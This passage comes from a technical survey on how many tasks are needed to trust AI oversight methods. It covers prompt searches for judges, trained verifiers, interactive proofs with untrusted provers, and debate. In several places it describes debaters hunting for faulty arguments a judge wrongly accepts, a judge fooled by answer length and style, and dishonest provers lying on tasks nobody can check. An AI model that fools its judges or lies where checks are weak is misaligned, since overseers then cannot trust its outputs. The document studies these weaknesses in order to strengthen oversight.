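With no training errors, the middle term disappears and the rest shrinks roughly as 1/n, the same fast rate as for a list that contains a perfect protocol. The experiments used δ = 0.1 and three priors: an empty one, one in which the language model first reads a short description of the task, and one learned from prompts that had done well in an earlier run.

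| What the search minimised | Prior | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | Task description | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| The bound | Empty | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| The bound | Task description | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| The bound | Learned from earlier prompts | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The search for low training error produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt had the lowest training error in the table, but the bound on its error was above 100 per cent and so guaranteed nothing. With the task description as prior, the search for a low bound produced "Is this hate speech?" Its bound was 46.8 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent error of a coin toss, although its test error was only 11.2 per cent. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the table does not establish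 that minimising the bound gives better prompts.

The paper gives the sample size as 160 examples in one place and 150 to 300 in another, and the formula produces 46.8 per cent at about 250 examples, not at 160. Either way, the result is better than that from directly counting all prompts, which gives no useful guarantee with a few hundred examples. Madras and colleagues also describe earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues in 2023, who obtained bounds within a few points of the test error on image classification with around 10,000 examples.

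If the team uses some of its tasks to learn the prior, it has to leave those tasks out when it measures the error, or use a bound that allows for the overlap. Leaving them out means it has fewer tasks for measuring the error.

### Numerical settings

Some parts of a protocol are numbers, such as the confidence at which the judge accepts an answer. The team can count prompts, but such a threshold can take infinitely many values, so the team can instead count the different results those values produce on the training tasks.

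Suppose the judge gives each answer a confidence score and accepts it if the score is at least t. As t rises, the verdict on any one task changes once, from accept to reject. On n tasks there are at most n changes, so all the possible thresholds produce at most n + 1 different patterns of right and wrong verdicts. For two tasks there are four conceivable patterns, and the thresholds can produce only three of them. This is why a single threshold has a pseudo-dimension of 1. (For right-or-wrong scores, the pseudo-dimension is the largest number of tasks on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern.)

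A stopping rule is slightly richer. Suppose a debate lasts up to ten rounds and ends as soon as the judge's confidence reaches t. For a recorded debate, raising t can change the stopping point at most nine times, so n tasks allow at most 9n + 1 patterns. Six tasks have 64 possible patterns, but the rule can produce at most 55 of them, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 5. In Gupta and Roughgarden's theorem, the required sample grows with the pseudo-dimension. The theorem applies to both rules even though t can take infinitely many values.

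This field is called data-driven algorithm design, and its bounds depend on how often the result changes as the setting varies. They give little information about prompts, where changing one word may alter every verdict. For a single threshold, a team can also avoid the general theory by choosing 100 values in advance. The formula for a fixed list then gives a sample size of about 1,660 tasks at ε = δ = 0.05.

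Before researchers searched over prompts, they learned settings from samples of tasks. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz and colleagues (2020) learned an ordered list of settings to try when training a new neural network, and needed more than 100 tasks to learn a good list. Each task was a whole training problem, which shows that a sample of tasks can take a lot of compute when the thing being learned is a procedure.

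### How much one task can change the result

Stability depends on how the search behaves, whereas the methods so far depend on how many protocols the search could have produced. If the team replaces one training task with a fresh one, reruns the whole search, and gets a protocol that does about as well on the removed task as the original protocol did, the search was not relying heavily on that task.

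Wei and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Let H be the result of the search and H⁽ⁱ⁾ the result when a fresh task replaces task i. The stability coefficient β is the average, over the n training tasks, of the expected difference between the errors of H and H⁽ⁱ⁾ on the original task i. Then

|E[L(H) − Lₙ(H)]| ≤ β.

This is because task i is a training task for H but a new task for H⁽ⁱ⁾, whose search did not use it. The expected error of H⁽ⁱ⁾ on task i therefore equals the expected error of the search's result on new tasks. Averaging the difference between the errors of H⁽ⁱ⁾ and H on task i over all n tasks gives the generalisation gap.

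The number of possible prompts does not appear in the formula. If replacing one task changed the final prompt in only 5 per cent of reruns, the average gap would be at most five points, even if the program could have written any of the 50,000²⁰⁰ prompts. But this bounds the average over many searches, and a team runs its search only once or a few times. β is also hard to establish. Wei and colleagues point out that small edits do not prove stability, and estimating β directly requires rerunning the entire search many times with different tasks.

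*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses stability to argue for a particular way of writing instructions. The program looks for failures that recur across many attempts and ignores oddities of single attempts, because an instruction that fits one odd task would probably disappear if that task were removed. This is a sensible rule for designing a search, but it does not give a team a value of β to put into the bound.

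### When the search reuses its validation tasks

Most search programs use two sets of tasks. They use failures on the training tasks to generate improvements, and scores on the validation tasks to decide whether to keep each new candidate. For a single candidate fixed before the validation tasks were drawn, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tasks needed to estimate its score, and this number does not depend on the size of the search. This guarantee does not directly cover a candidate written using earlier validation scores, because that candidate depends on the validation tasks.

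An invented example shows how quickly this can go wrong. A program has 51 judge prompts for yes-or-no questions, and every verdict is an independent coin toss. It scores the prompts on 100 validation tasks, reverses the verdicts of any prompt that scores below 50 per cent, and combines all 51 by majority vote. After the reversals, each prompt is right on about 54 per cent of the validation tasks through luck, and the majority vote is right on about 72 per cent. On new tasks the vote is right on 50 per cent. Counting the vote, the program has tested only 52 protocols. If all 52 had been fixed in advance, the union bound would allow a margin of 19.5 points on 100 tasks. The typical error here is larger, at about 22 points, because the program used the validation results of the 51 prompts to build the majority vote.

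Drawing fresh validation tasks in each round, as in the previous section, makes the bound valid again because the new tasks have not influenced that round's candidates. But a long search then needs many tasks: 69,100 in total for fifty rounds with one candidate each and a margin of ten points.

Wei and colleagues mention statistical methods for safely reusing validation tasks as an alternative. One simple approach is to limit what the program learns from those tasks. Suppose it tests fifty candidates one after another on the same set and receives only a yes or no on whether each one beat the best so far. Its next candidate can depend on the validation tasks only through these answers, so there are fewer than 2⁵⁰ candidates it could test. Counting all of them gives about 7,700 tasks for the same ten-point margin on differences, compared with 69,100 with fresh sets. If the program instead receives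 each score rounded to a whole percentage point, the figure is about 46,000. If it reads the transcripts of its validation failures, this count gives no useful limit, and the team has to count every possible prompt again.

Published systems often ignore these conditions. According to Wei and colleagues, Self-Harness reuses a held-out set to check for regressions, and HarnessBank screens candidates on its training tasks before a separate final test. Shen and colleagues report that SkillCat, SkillAdapter and Trace2Skill check an edit on the failures that prompted it or on a subset of the training tasks. The validation bound that Shen and colleagues give has no term for the number of candidates compared, so it holds for one candidate but not for the best of several.

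Shen and colleagues also had a coding assistant edit an agent's instructions without validation, using the records of one batch of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark and a document-reading benchmark, the edited instructions did better than those from a longer search with validation, but on a spreadsheet benchmark they did worse than the original instructions. Only a separate set of tasks could have shown before the final test whether the edits helped.

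### Prompt searches on real tasks

All the systems in the following experiments solve tasks, and none supervises another system. The experiments are therefore evidence about how searches overfit, not about how well a debate protocol found by search would work. The closest published work to a search over judging protocols seems to be a comparison of judge panels by Zhu and colleagues, who chose from lists of at most 42 options and wrote no new ones.

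In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The agent had two prompts, one for planning and one for research. A program called GEPA gave a stronger language model the records of the agent's attempts and comments on what had gone wrong, then had it rewrite a prompt. The score, from 0 to 1, was zero if the answer was wrong and otherwise depended on whether the citations worked and supported the claims.

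The search used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks and produced six new candidate prompts. The researchers then tested the best one on 500 tasks from 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets. The new prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the validation tasks (from 0.672 to 0.874) and by 0.079 on the test tasks (from 0.702 to 0.781), with a 95 per cent interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the test gain. It improved the score on 287 test tasks, worsened it on 147 and left it unchanged on 66. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a language model's output varies from run to run. Still, a prompt that is better on average can do worse on more than a quarter of tasks, which would matter if those tasks were the dangerous ones.

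Two more searches with different random seeds had test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. All three test gains were clearly above zero, but each was 0.034 to 0.160 smaller than the corresponding validation gain.

The shortfall does not seem to come from the program memorising answers. About half of the planning prompt and two fifths of the research prompt consisted of training questions with their answers and sources, but these copied answers did not raise the score. When Lumer and colleagues ran the agent on those 24 training questions, the new prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics.

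They conclude that the program selected a lucky candidate on a small, noisy validation set, and the numbers are consistent with that. In the main test, the change in score on a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average change over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, even without picking the best of several candidates. A shortfall of 0.123 is just under two standard errors. The worst-case formula is much more pessimistic. For seven prompts fixed in advance and 24 tasks, it allows an error of up to 34 points in each measured score, so it could not have shown beforehand that this search would find a real improvement.

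The researchers also varied the feedback. In the usual version, the program received separate comments on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims. In another version, it received only one overall number. On 120 new tasks, two searches with the detailed comments produced an average gain of 0.075, and two with the single number produced an average loss of 0.021. Two searches per version are too few for a precise comparison, but the direction makes sense because a single number gives the program little information about what to change. Detailed feedback is useful on training tasks, but giving it on validation tasks would let the program fit them.

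The search may also have found rules that a person could have written. One version of the best prompt left out the memorised answers and kept only the general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim. On 100 test tasks this version gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, although the interval for the 0.047 includes zero. If a few rules account for most of the benefit, the effective size of the search was much smaller than the number of possible prompts suggests.

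In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the whole search to a language-model agent called ReASearch, which decides what to test and when to go back to an earlier version. It can read the full record of each training attempt but sees only the average score on the validation tasks. In one search, it wrote prompts for a smaller model solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 45 problems for training and 45 for validation.

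The agent added advice on particular kinds of mathematics, and the training score rose from 60 to 66.7 per cent. The validation score fell from 51.1 per cent with the original prompt to 50.2 per cent. The agent recorded that such advice harms performance on new problems and spent the rest of the search removing it. But each validation score came from five attempts at 45 problems, or 225 answers, so the drop was only two answers. The training gain did not carry over to the validation problems, but there is no good evidence that the advice did any harm.

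The agent's final prompt combined parts of earlier prompts, and the agent never validated it. On 30 new problems, attempted five times each, this prompt scored 52.0 per cent and the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3 per cent, a difference of four answers out of 150. A team that wants a guarantee from its validation tasks has to run the final prompt on them, even if the last edit seems sensible.

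Averaged over three searches, ReASearch improved test scores on all four sets of tasks. The gain was about 2 points on simple arithmetic problems, 5 on questions that combine several documents, 6 on AIME and 18 on command-line tasks. Searches with a few dozen tasks can therefore find prompts that work on new ones, although the worst-case formulas show that a sample this small cannot guarantee it.

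### Searching over whole workflows

A workflow search can change the number of AI systems and how they communicate, as well as their prompts. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept a record of every workflow their searches tried, including the failures. This gave them 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle, from 1,701 searches of up to 20 rounds each. The building blocks included debate, in which each AI system reads the others' proposals and revises its own, and a shared document that the systems take turns adding to. Exact rules checked the answers, so the systems did not have to persuade a weaker judge.

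Workflows from the same search are similar because the program makes each one by editing an earlier one, so the number of independent observations is closer to 1,701 than to 28,568. A random split would put nearly identical workflows in both the training and test data. The researchers therefore kept each search whole when dividing the data, with about 69 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 16 per cent for the final test. In the final test, each puzzle had between 4 and 14 searches.

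A second program then looked for features of the workflows that predicted their scores. On the puzzles where prediction worked, workflows with a shared document did better than those without one, by a median of 7 percentage points in the training searches and 13.5 in the test searches. Workflows with longer prompts also did better, by 7 and 12 points. Workflows that began with several systems working separately and then combined their answers in a single step did about 4 points worse in both. The paper presents the first result as showing that shared documents outperform debate, but the comparison group contains every workflow without a shared document. The average scores for the two are closer, at 23 per cent for shared documents and 18 per cent for debate.

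These differences carried over to new searches on the same puzzles. Each search for a given puzzle and difficulty level used the same 20 questions, so the test did not cover new questions, let alone new kinds of puzzle. An oversight team would need to hold out tasks as well as searches, since it wants to know how a protocol will do on work that nobody has scored. The searches also did not assign features to workflows at random. A search may add a shared document or a longer prompt only after it has found a promising design, in which case the feature would correlate with high scores without causing them.

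## Training a judge to check arguments

A prompt search changes only the judge's instructions. A team can also train the underlying model on arguments labelled as correct or faulty. The classification formulas from the last two sections would give the required sample size if the judge were used only on arguments like those in its training data. But debaters win by persuading the judge, so they are rewarded for finding arguments it misclassifies.

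Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the faulty arguments that a language model produces. A debater that can draft 100 independent faulty arguments and check which ones the judge accepts has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 500 drafts, the chance is over 99 per cent. A judge that is 99 per cent accurate on sampled arguments may therefore lose almost every time to a debater that searches for arguments the judge wrongly accepts.

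*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) put trained judges under mild pressure of this kind. Each judge scored many solutions to a mathematics problem, all from one fixed model, and the researchers recorded how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. A wrong solution can rank first if the judge scores it too highly. But the researchers deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so it never learned to fool the judge.

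### Arguments from a known source

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) work out how many examples a judge needs under several definitions of success. Their verifier is a function h that takes a task and a sequence of reasoning steps and outputs YES if the last step follows from what came before. To check a whole argument, the learner runs h on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. The argument passes if every output is YES. Otherwise, the first NO marks the first faulty step.

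In simple verification, tasks and arguments are drawn together from one distribution D. Each training argument is labelled with its first faulty step, if it has one. The set of candidate verifiers, H, contains a perfect one, h\*. The learner outputs any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training arguments. As with a list that contains a perfect protocol, (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen verifier's error on new arguments from D is at most ε. For 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 199 labelled arguments. If H is infinite, the VC dimension (the pseudo-dimension for yes-or-no functions) times the logarithm of the longest argument's length replaces ln |H|, so long arguments need only slightly more data than short ones.

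The guarantee covers only arguments from D. Balcan and colleagues point out that merely using the verifier can lead a model to produce arguments outside D. For example, a model that is told step 7 is faulty will change that step and resubmit until an argument passes, and the theorem does not bound the verifier's error on these revised arguments.

A judge can also do well on D for the wrong reason. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a judge trained to check solutions in mathematics, code and logic. By mistake, all the correct solutions in the training data came from a family of models that writes at length, and all the incorrect ones from a family that writes tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style, so a debater could have fooled it by writing more. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced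 set of new solutions levelled off, and its written reasoning still appeared to be about mathematics. Rebalancing the data fixed the problem. More data from the original source would not have helped, because preferring long answers worked well on all of it.

### Rejecting every wrong argument

Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger goal, trustable verification, in which tasks are drawn from D but arguments may be produced in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier must judge every possible argument correctly on all but a fraction ε of tasks.

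If each task has only a few correct arguments, the learner can construct the errors it needs from them, without examples of every possible error. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each step is one of 100 permitted moves, and only one argument is correct. There are 99 wrong moves at each step of the correct argument, which gives 990 arguments that are correct until their last step. Every faulty argument first goes wrong at one of these 990 moves, so a verifier that accepts the correct argument and rejects the 990 wrong moves will reject all 100¹⁰ − 1 faulty complete arguments.

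Each task thus becomes a single pass-or-fail trial for each candidate, so the same formula applies. For 1,000 candidates, 199 tasks are enough.

The training data is hard to supply because a trusted source must provide every correct argument for each task. The verifier learns to reject any argument the source leaves out, even a valid one. The learner also has to go through every possible wrong step, which is feasible with 100 possible moves but not with every sentence a debater might write.

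Such a verifier can also be used to solve the tasks. To find the correct ten-step argument, somebody could try each of the 100 moves as a first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for each later step, and finish after at most 1,000 checks. Balcan and colleagues prove that when there is a single correct argument and a small set of moves, learning to verify each step is equivalent to learning to write the argument. But scalable oversight is meant for judges that cannot do the work themselves. The equivalence does not hold if the set of possible steps is very large, or if the verifier can wait until a faulty argument is complete before rejecting it. For some logic puzzles, for instance, a finished solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently.

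### One correct argument per task

Most tasks have many correct arguments, but a team would usually have only one for each training task. Balcan and colleagues assume that this one is a random draw from the task's correct arguments. They also relax the goal so that, on all but a fraction ε of tasks, the verifier must still reject every faulty argument but need only accept a fraction 1 − η of the correct ones.

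Their algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the training arguments. It then accepts a new argument only if all the surviving candidates accept it.

The perfect verifier h\* always survives, since it accepts every correct argument. It therefore accepts any argument that all the survivors accept, so the algorithm never accepts a faulty one. This holds on any task, even one from outside D, and after any number of training examples. The only possible mistake is to reject a correct argument, and the training examples are there to make this rare.

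To count how many it takes, consider any group of candidates, and let r be the fraction of correct arguments that at least one member of the group rejects. The whole group survives n training arguments with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−rn). The survivors could be any group, and |H| candidates form 2^|H| groups, so the union bound has to cover all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the survivors together reject at most a fraction (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n of correct arguments. If the algorithm rejected more than a fraction η of the correct arguments on more than a fraction ε of tasks, its overall rejection rate would be above ηε. It is therefore enough to have

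n ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε),

or O((|H| + log(1/δ))/(ηε)). The number of candidates now enters directly and not through its logarithm. With 1,000 candidates, ε = δ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and all constants set to one, the formula gives about 200,600 tasks, roughly a thousand times as many as before. (The factor of ln 2 would lower this to about 139,000.) A factor of ten comes from η, and the remaining factor of about a hundred comes from replacing ln |H| with |H|.

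No algorithm can avoid this in general. Balcan and colleagues construct a case with a single task whose possible arguments fall into |H| separate groups. One group, chosen at random, is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects exactly one group. With 1,000 candidates, 250 correct arguments show that at most 250 groups are not faulty. A verifier that accepts at least half of all correct arguments must then accept some from at least 250 groups the learner has not seen, and the chance that one of these is the faulty group is at least a third.

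In this construction, a single example of a faulty argument would identify the faulty group. The sample complexity is linear in |H| because the learner is trained only on correct arguments. This linear dependence also disappears if H is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, H also contains the verifier that accepts exactly the arguments both accept. The algorithm's output is then in H, so the union bound needs to cover only |H| verifiers instead of 2^|H| groups.

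Balcan and colleagues give an example with n axioms and 2ⁿ verifiers, each of which allows a different subset of the axioms. The algorithm allows only the axioms that appear in the training arguments. With ten axioms, there are 1,024 verifiers. At the settings above, about 1,990 training arguments are enough, compared with about 205,400 for an arbitrary set of 1,024 verifiers.

| What the team supplies | What the verifier achieves | Examples for 1,000 candidates |
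|---|---|---|
| Arguments with the first faulty step marked | Right on 95% of arguments from the same source | 199 |
| Tasks with every correct argument, and a finite list of steps | Right on every argument for 95% of tasks | 199 |
| Tasks with one random correct argument | Accepts no faulty argument, and accepts at least 90% of correct ones for 95% of tasks | about 200,600 |
| The same, with H closed under intersection | The same | about 1,980 |

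The difference is far larger for realistic judges. If the candidates are all possible 200-token prompts for a language model, the logarithmic formula gives about 43,300 examples, while the linear formula gives a number with more than 940 digits. Nobody knows whether the arguments that a language model accepts under different prompts have enough structure to lower the linear figure.

All four rows also require H to contain a perfect verifier. The claim that the algorithm never accepts a faulty argument depends on this assumption, which is a strong one in scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the debaters. If every candidate misses the same subtle kind of false premise, they will all accept arguments that depend on it, and requiring unanimity will not prevent the error.

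### Help from an untrusted prover

Balcan and colleagues leave open whether interaction could get around the linear bound. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied this idea to learning in 2021 and called it PAC verification. Here the verifier is a team that wants a good classifier from some class, which could be a class of judges, and the prover is an AI system with more data or computing power that offers to help find one.

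Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, define two requirements for the verifier. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with high probability, output a classifier whose error is at most α times that of the best classifier in the class, plus ε. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier must have at most a small chance of accepting a noticeably worse classifier, whatever the prover's computing power. The class need not contain a perfect classifier, so the definition avoids the assumption in the table above.

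The savings can be large. Suppose that whether an argument is sound depends on only k of its n recorded features, and nobody knows which k. Gur and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier needs a number of random labelled examples proportional to 2ᵏ. This number doesn't depend on n, so for a given k it is the same with a thousand features as with a million. They obtain a similar result for finding the parity patterns that best match the labels. A parity pattern depends on whether an odd or even number of chosen features are present. The earlier protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues for this problem needed more examples as n grew.

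These protocols assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which is not true of arguments in natural language. They are also designed so that the honest prover can run efficiently. Gur and colleagues show that the problem becomes trivial without this condition, because a verifier helped by an honest prover with unlimited computing power can learn any class from a constant number of labelled examples, under any distribution.

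A verifier can use an untrusted prover's answers by checking a small share of them. To estimate a classifier's error to within η, the verifier can ask the prover to answer about 1/η² unlabelled tasks, mixed with about 1/η tasks whose answers the verifier already has, without revealing which they are. A prover that lies on more than a fraction η of tasks will probably get at least one of the known answers wrong. With η = 0.01 and constants set to one, the prover answers 10,000 unlabelled tasks and the team supplies 100 trusted answers.

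### Two provers that compete

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) reduces the 100 to one by adding a second prover. The verifier has to choose the better of two models, for example two trained judges, and each prover might promote a different one. At least one prover is honest, but the verifier does not know which. With high probability, the chosen model's error must be at most α times the smaller of the two models' errors, plus η.

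With α = 1, the verifier draws about 1/η² unlabelled tasks and asks both provers for the true answer to each task and for the two models' outputs. If the provers agree on everything, the verifier uses their values, which must be right because one prover is honest. If they disagree, the verifier looks up one disputed value to identify the liar, then takes all its values from the other prover. Detecting a five-point difference between two protocols took about 620 trusted answers in the earlier example. Here the provers would supply those answers, and the team would need to check at most one.

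The lookup has to be a query, in which the verifier chooses a task and obtains its true answer. Canetti and colleagues prove that if the verifier sees true answers only for randomly drawn tasks, it needs at least about 1/η of them, even with two provers. For example, if the models give different answers on only 1 per cent of tasks, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 50 random tasks will include none of these, and the verifier then cannot tell which prover is telling the truth about them. With a query, the verifier can check a disputed task directly. A verifier that knows nothing about the distribution beyond its samples must also draw at least about 1/η tasks, but these can be unlabelled.

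When both models are very accurate, comparing them on random tasks requires a very large sample, even if most of the tasks are unlabelled. If one model errs on one task in a million and the other on two in a million, the sample would need to contain millions of tasks to separate them. In a protocol by Canetti and colleagues, the provers instead help the verifier to sample only from tasks on which the models disagree. For right-or-wrong scores and equally likely tasks, the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times the better one's, and the verifier still makes only one query to the true answers. However, the honest prover may need time exponential in the length of a task's description. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no protocol that works for all models can avoid this.

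In scalable oversight, the verifier's query for a trusted answer is the demanding part of refereed learning, because a dishonest prover can choose where to lie and would do best to lie on tasks whose answers nobody can check. The method would therefore save trusted answers only if an expert could settle any task that came up, at whatever expense. Canetti and colleagues have in mind predictions about proteins, where a laboratory could run one costly experiment instead of thousands. The requirement of one honest prover matters just as much. If both provers are copies of the same model and share a mistake, they will agree on the wrong answer and the verifier will never query the correct one.

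### Learning how to question a prover

In PAC verification and refereed learning, people design the protocol by hand, whereas *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that learn it. The verifier and prover are both neural networks, and the verifier has a set of tasks with trusted answers. In one example, a strong AI system writes a program, and a weaker one questions it to decide whether the program meets its specification.

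A team can train the verifier to minimise either its average error over the labelled tasks or its error on the worst of them. Hammond and Adam-Day prefer a small worst-case error for safety-critical uses. But a sample gives little information about the worst case over all tasks. If a verifier fixed before testing makes no errors on 1,000 random tasks, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3 per cent of all tasks. A prover might still fool it every time on any of the tasks where it fails.

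The rules of the exchange also matter. In a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that training both until neither can improve does not always give a reliable verifier. For some problems, a stable outcome of the training game is not a valid proof system, or vice versa. With several rounds of questions, a single prover can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle, and two provers that the verifier questions separately can settle a still larger class. Like the original theorem about debate, these results do not address learning.

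Training the judge and the debater against each other may still be the best practical defence against misleading arguments. The judge's training data then includes arguments that fooled earlier versions of it. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Kirchner and colleagues used this method in 2024 over several rounds of reinforcement learning, and that their verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks. The guarantee from simple verification still does not cover a debater that finds a new kind of argument.

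Amit and colleagues reversed these roles in 2024 with self-proving models, in which a person designs the verifier and the AI system learns to prove its answers to it. If the verifier is sound on every task, more training data makes the AI system succeed more often but does not affect whether an accepted answer can be trusted. This is a great advantage in fields such as formal mathematics, where people can write such a verifier. For arguments in ordinary language, the judge has to be learned, and debaters who do not know what it accepts must also learn which arguments will convince it.

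### Transfer to new models and subjects

Even without deliberately misleading arguments, a trained judge will meet models and subjects that its training data did not include. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) measured both kinds of change. Its system, Precog-RM, uses a record of an AI agent's actions and the responses it got to predict whether the agent's attempt at a task succeeded. A fixed text encoder turns each action and response into a list of numbers, and a small two-layer neural network learns to combine these lists. For each new task, the system needs a few labelled attempts, usually four successes and four failures. It then classifies other attempts by whether they are closer to the average success or the average failure.

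The experiment used three benchmarks (customer service, calling software functions, and medical diagnosis) and three language models as agents. The score is AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All tests used tasks not in the training data.

When the training attempts came from one language model, the average score on attempts by the other two was 0.795. With two models in the training data, the score on the third was 0.835, close to the 0.86 or so for models in the training data. Scores improved for all three models. Gill and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of models alone, because all three attempted the same list of tasks. But they discarded tasks on which a model had too few successes or failures, which left 36 function-calling tasks for one model and 93 for another. Adding a model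 could therefore also add tasks, which may account for part of the gain.

On a benchmark missing from the training data, however, the system scored no higher than an untrained network, regardless of how much other data it was trained on. The untrained network's answers are not random guesses, because it also gets the encoder's output and the labelled attempts for each task. A system trained on all three benchmarks did as well on each as a system trained on that benchmark alone, so one judge can cover several subjects if there is training data for all of them.

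Gill and colleagues also used the predictions in place of true outcomes while training an agent on customer service tasks. When the confidence of a prediction passed a threshold, the system stopped the attempt and used the prediction as the reward. Ordinary training raised the agent's success rate from 20.8 to 35.0 per cent. A version that used 47 per cent less computation reached 31.9 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. A version with a lower confidence threshold used 63 per cent less computation but reached only 28.3 per cent, so the judge's errors had begun to harm the training.

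Li and colleagues make a much more optimistic claim about another judge, which was trained only on mathematics, with no information except whether each answer was correct. They write that it transfers to "all other domains", including code and logic. They argue that correctness is the same idea in every subject, so a judge that learns it from mathematics can apply it elsewhere. As evidence they cite *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with their paper.

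Duo and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters in two stages. They first rewarded it for correctly judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were right or wrong. Half the solutions were wrong. The problems came from a pool of 113,000 with known answers, and two language models wrote the solutions. The researchers then trained the same model to solve the problems. On tests of science, coding, logic, general knowledge and following instructions, it averaged 78.1 per cent, compared with 73.7 for a model trained for the same number of steps only on solving mathematics problems, and 74.5 for the model before either stage of training.

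These scores measure problem solving. Duo and colleagues report no accuracy for judging other people's or models' solutions outside mathematics, and they do not compare their judge with judges trained on other subjects, so their results do not support the claim that the judge transfers. The most suggestive result is that a model given only the judging stage scored 77.8 per cent on the same tests. Learning to judge mathematics raised its average in other subjects by 3.3 points, so it seems to have learned something general. This could be an ability to recognise errors or a change in how the model writes out its reasoning, which Duo and colleagues also observed.

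The two experiments measured different abilities, so their results do not contradict each other. Their designs also make different results unsurprising. Precog-RM's trainable part is a small network that starts with no knowledge of any subject, and the signs of a successful customer service call may have little in common with the signs of a correct diagnosis. The model in JudgeRLVR had already learned about code, science and logic before it was trained to judge. However, Precog-RM gained nothing from training on other subjects even though it received labelled attempts for every new task, and a judge in scalable oversight would often have no such labels.

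A researcher could test this directly and inexpensively by giving the mathematics-trained judge equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to coding and logic problems, matched for length and style, and comparing its verdicts with those of the same model before training. To find out whether the judge is fit for debate, the researcher would also have to let another model search for wrong solutions that the judge accepts, which neither experiment did.

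## Debaters that must learn what the judge accepts

If the judge is fixed, for example a person with settled views about evidence, the debaters have to learn which arguments it accepts. Lechner and colleagues study this problem, and they think earlier theories of debate were wrong about where an AI system's advantage lies. In those theories, the debaters have much more computing power than the judge, enough to solve problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any computer will solve such problems in the worst case. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve one, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. If AI systems are ahead of people because of what they have learned, a theory of oversight needs to include that learning.

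### Verdicts in place of answers

In each round, the environment poses a task whose answer is 0 or 1. One debater, the Proposer, states an answer. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, then take turns giving n arguments each. The verifier v\* reads the task and the arguments and returns a verdict. Both debaters see the verdict, but they are not told whether the Proposer's answer was correct.

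The debaters know a class V of possible verifiers that contains v\*, but they do not know which member it is. Each verifier in V determines a true answer to every task. With one argument per side, the true answer to x is the only y for which

there is an argument p such that v(x, p, r) = y for every reply r.

With more arguments per side, the Proposer must be able to keep answering whatever the Responder says until the verdict is y. The true answer is therefore the one the judge would reach after a perfectly argued debate, though a badly argued debate can still end in the wrong verdict. If a judge has a prejudice that no argument can shift, the prejudiced answer counts as true under this definition.

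Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the same question comes up in every round. Each debater can make one of two arguments, 0 or 1. If the Proposer makes the decisive argument, c, the judge always gives the true answer, b. Otherwise, the judge gives whichever answer the Responder argues for.

| Proposer's argument | Verdict if Responder argues 0 | Verdict if Responder argues 1 |
|---|---|---|
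| c (decisive) | b | b |
| The other one | 0 | 1 |

The debaters know neither b nor c, so there are four possible verifiers. If they cooperate, they can find the answer in two rounds. In the first round, the Proposer answers 0 and makes argument 0, and the Responder also argues 0. A verdict of 1 proves that the true answer is 1, because the judge cannot have got that verdict from the Responder. If the verdict is 0, the Proposer answers 1 in the second round and makes argument 1, while the Responder argues 0 again. The Proposer has now made both arguments, so if the true answer were 1, one of the two verdicts would have been 1. The debaters make exactly one mistake, whatever b and c are. No fixed plan can guarantee fewer, since the first answer might be wrong.

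### The debate learning dimension

For larger classes, Lechner and colleagues describe the environment's possible plans as debate trees. Each node contains a task and, except at the first node, the verdict from the previous round. A node has one branch for every move the debaters could make, where a move is a proposed answer together with all the arguments on both sides. In the example above, each node has eight branches. Each branch leads to a node containing the environment's planned verdict on that move and the next task. Along every path through the tree, at least one verifier in V must agree with all the verdicts.

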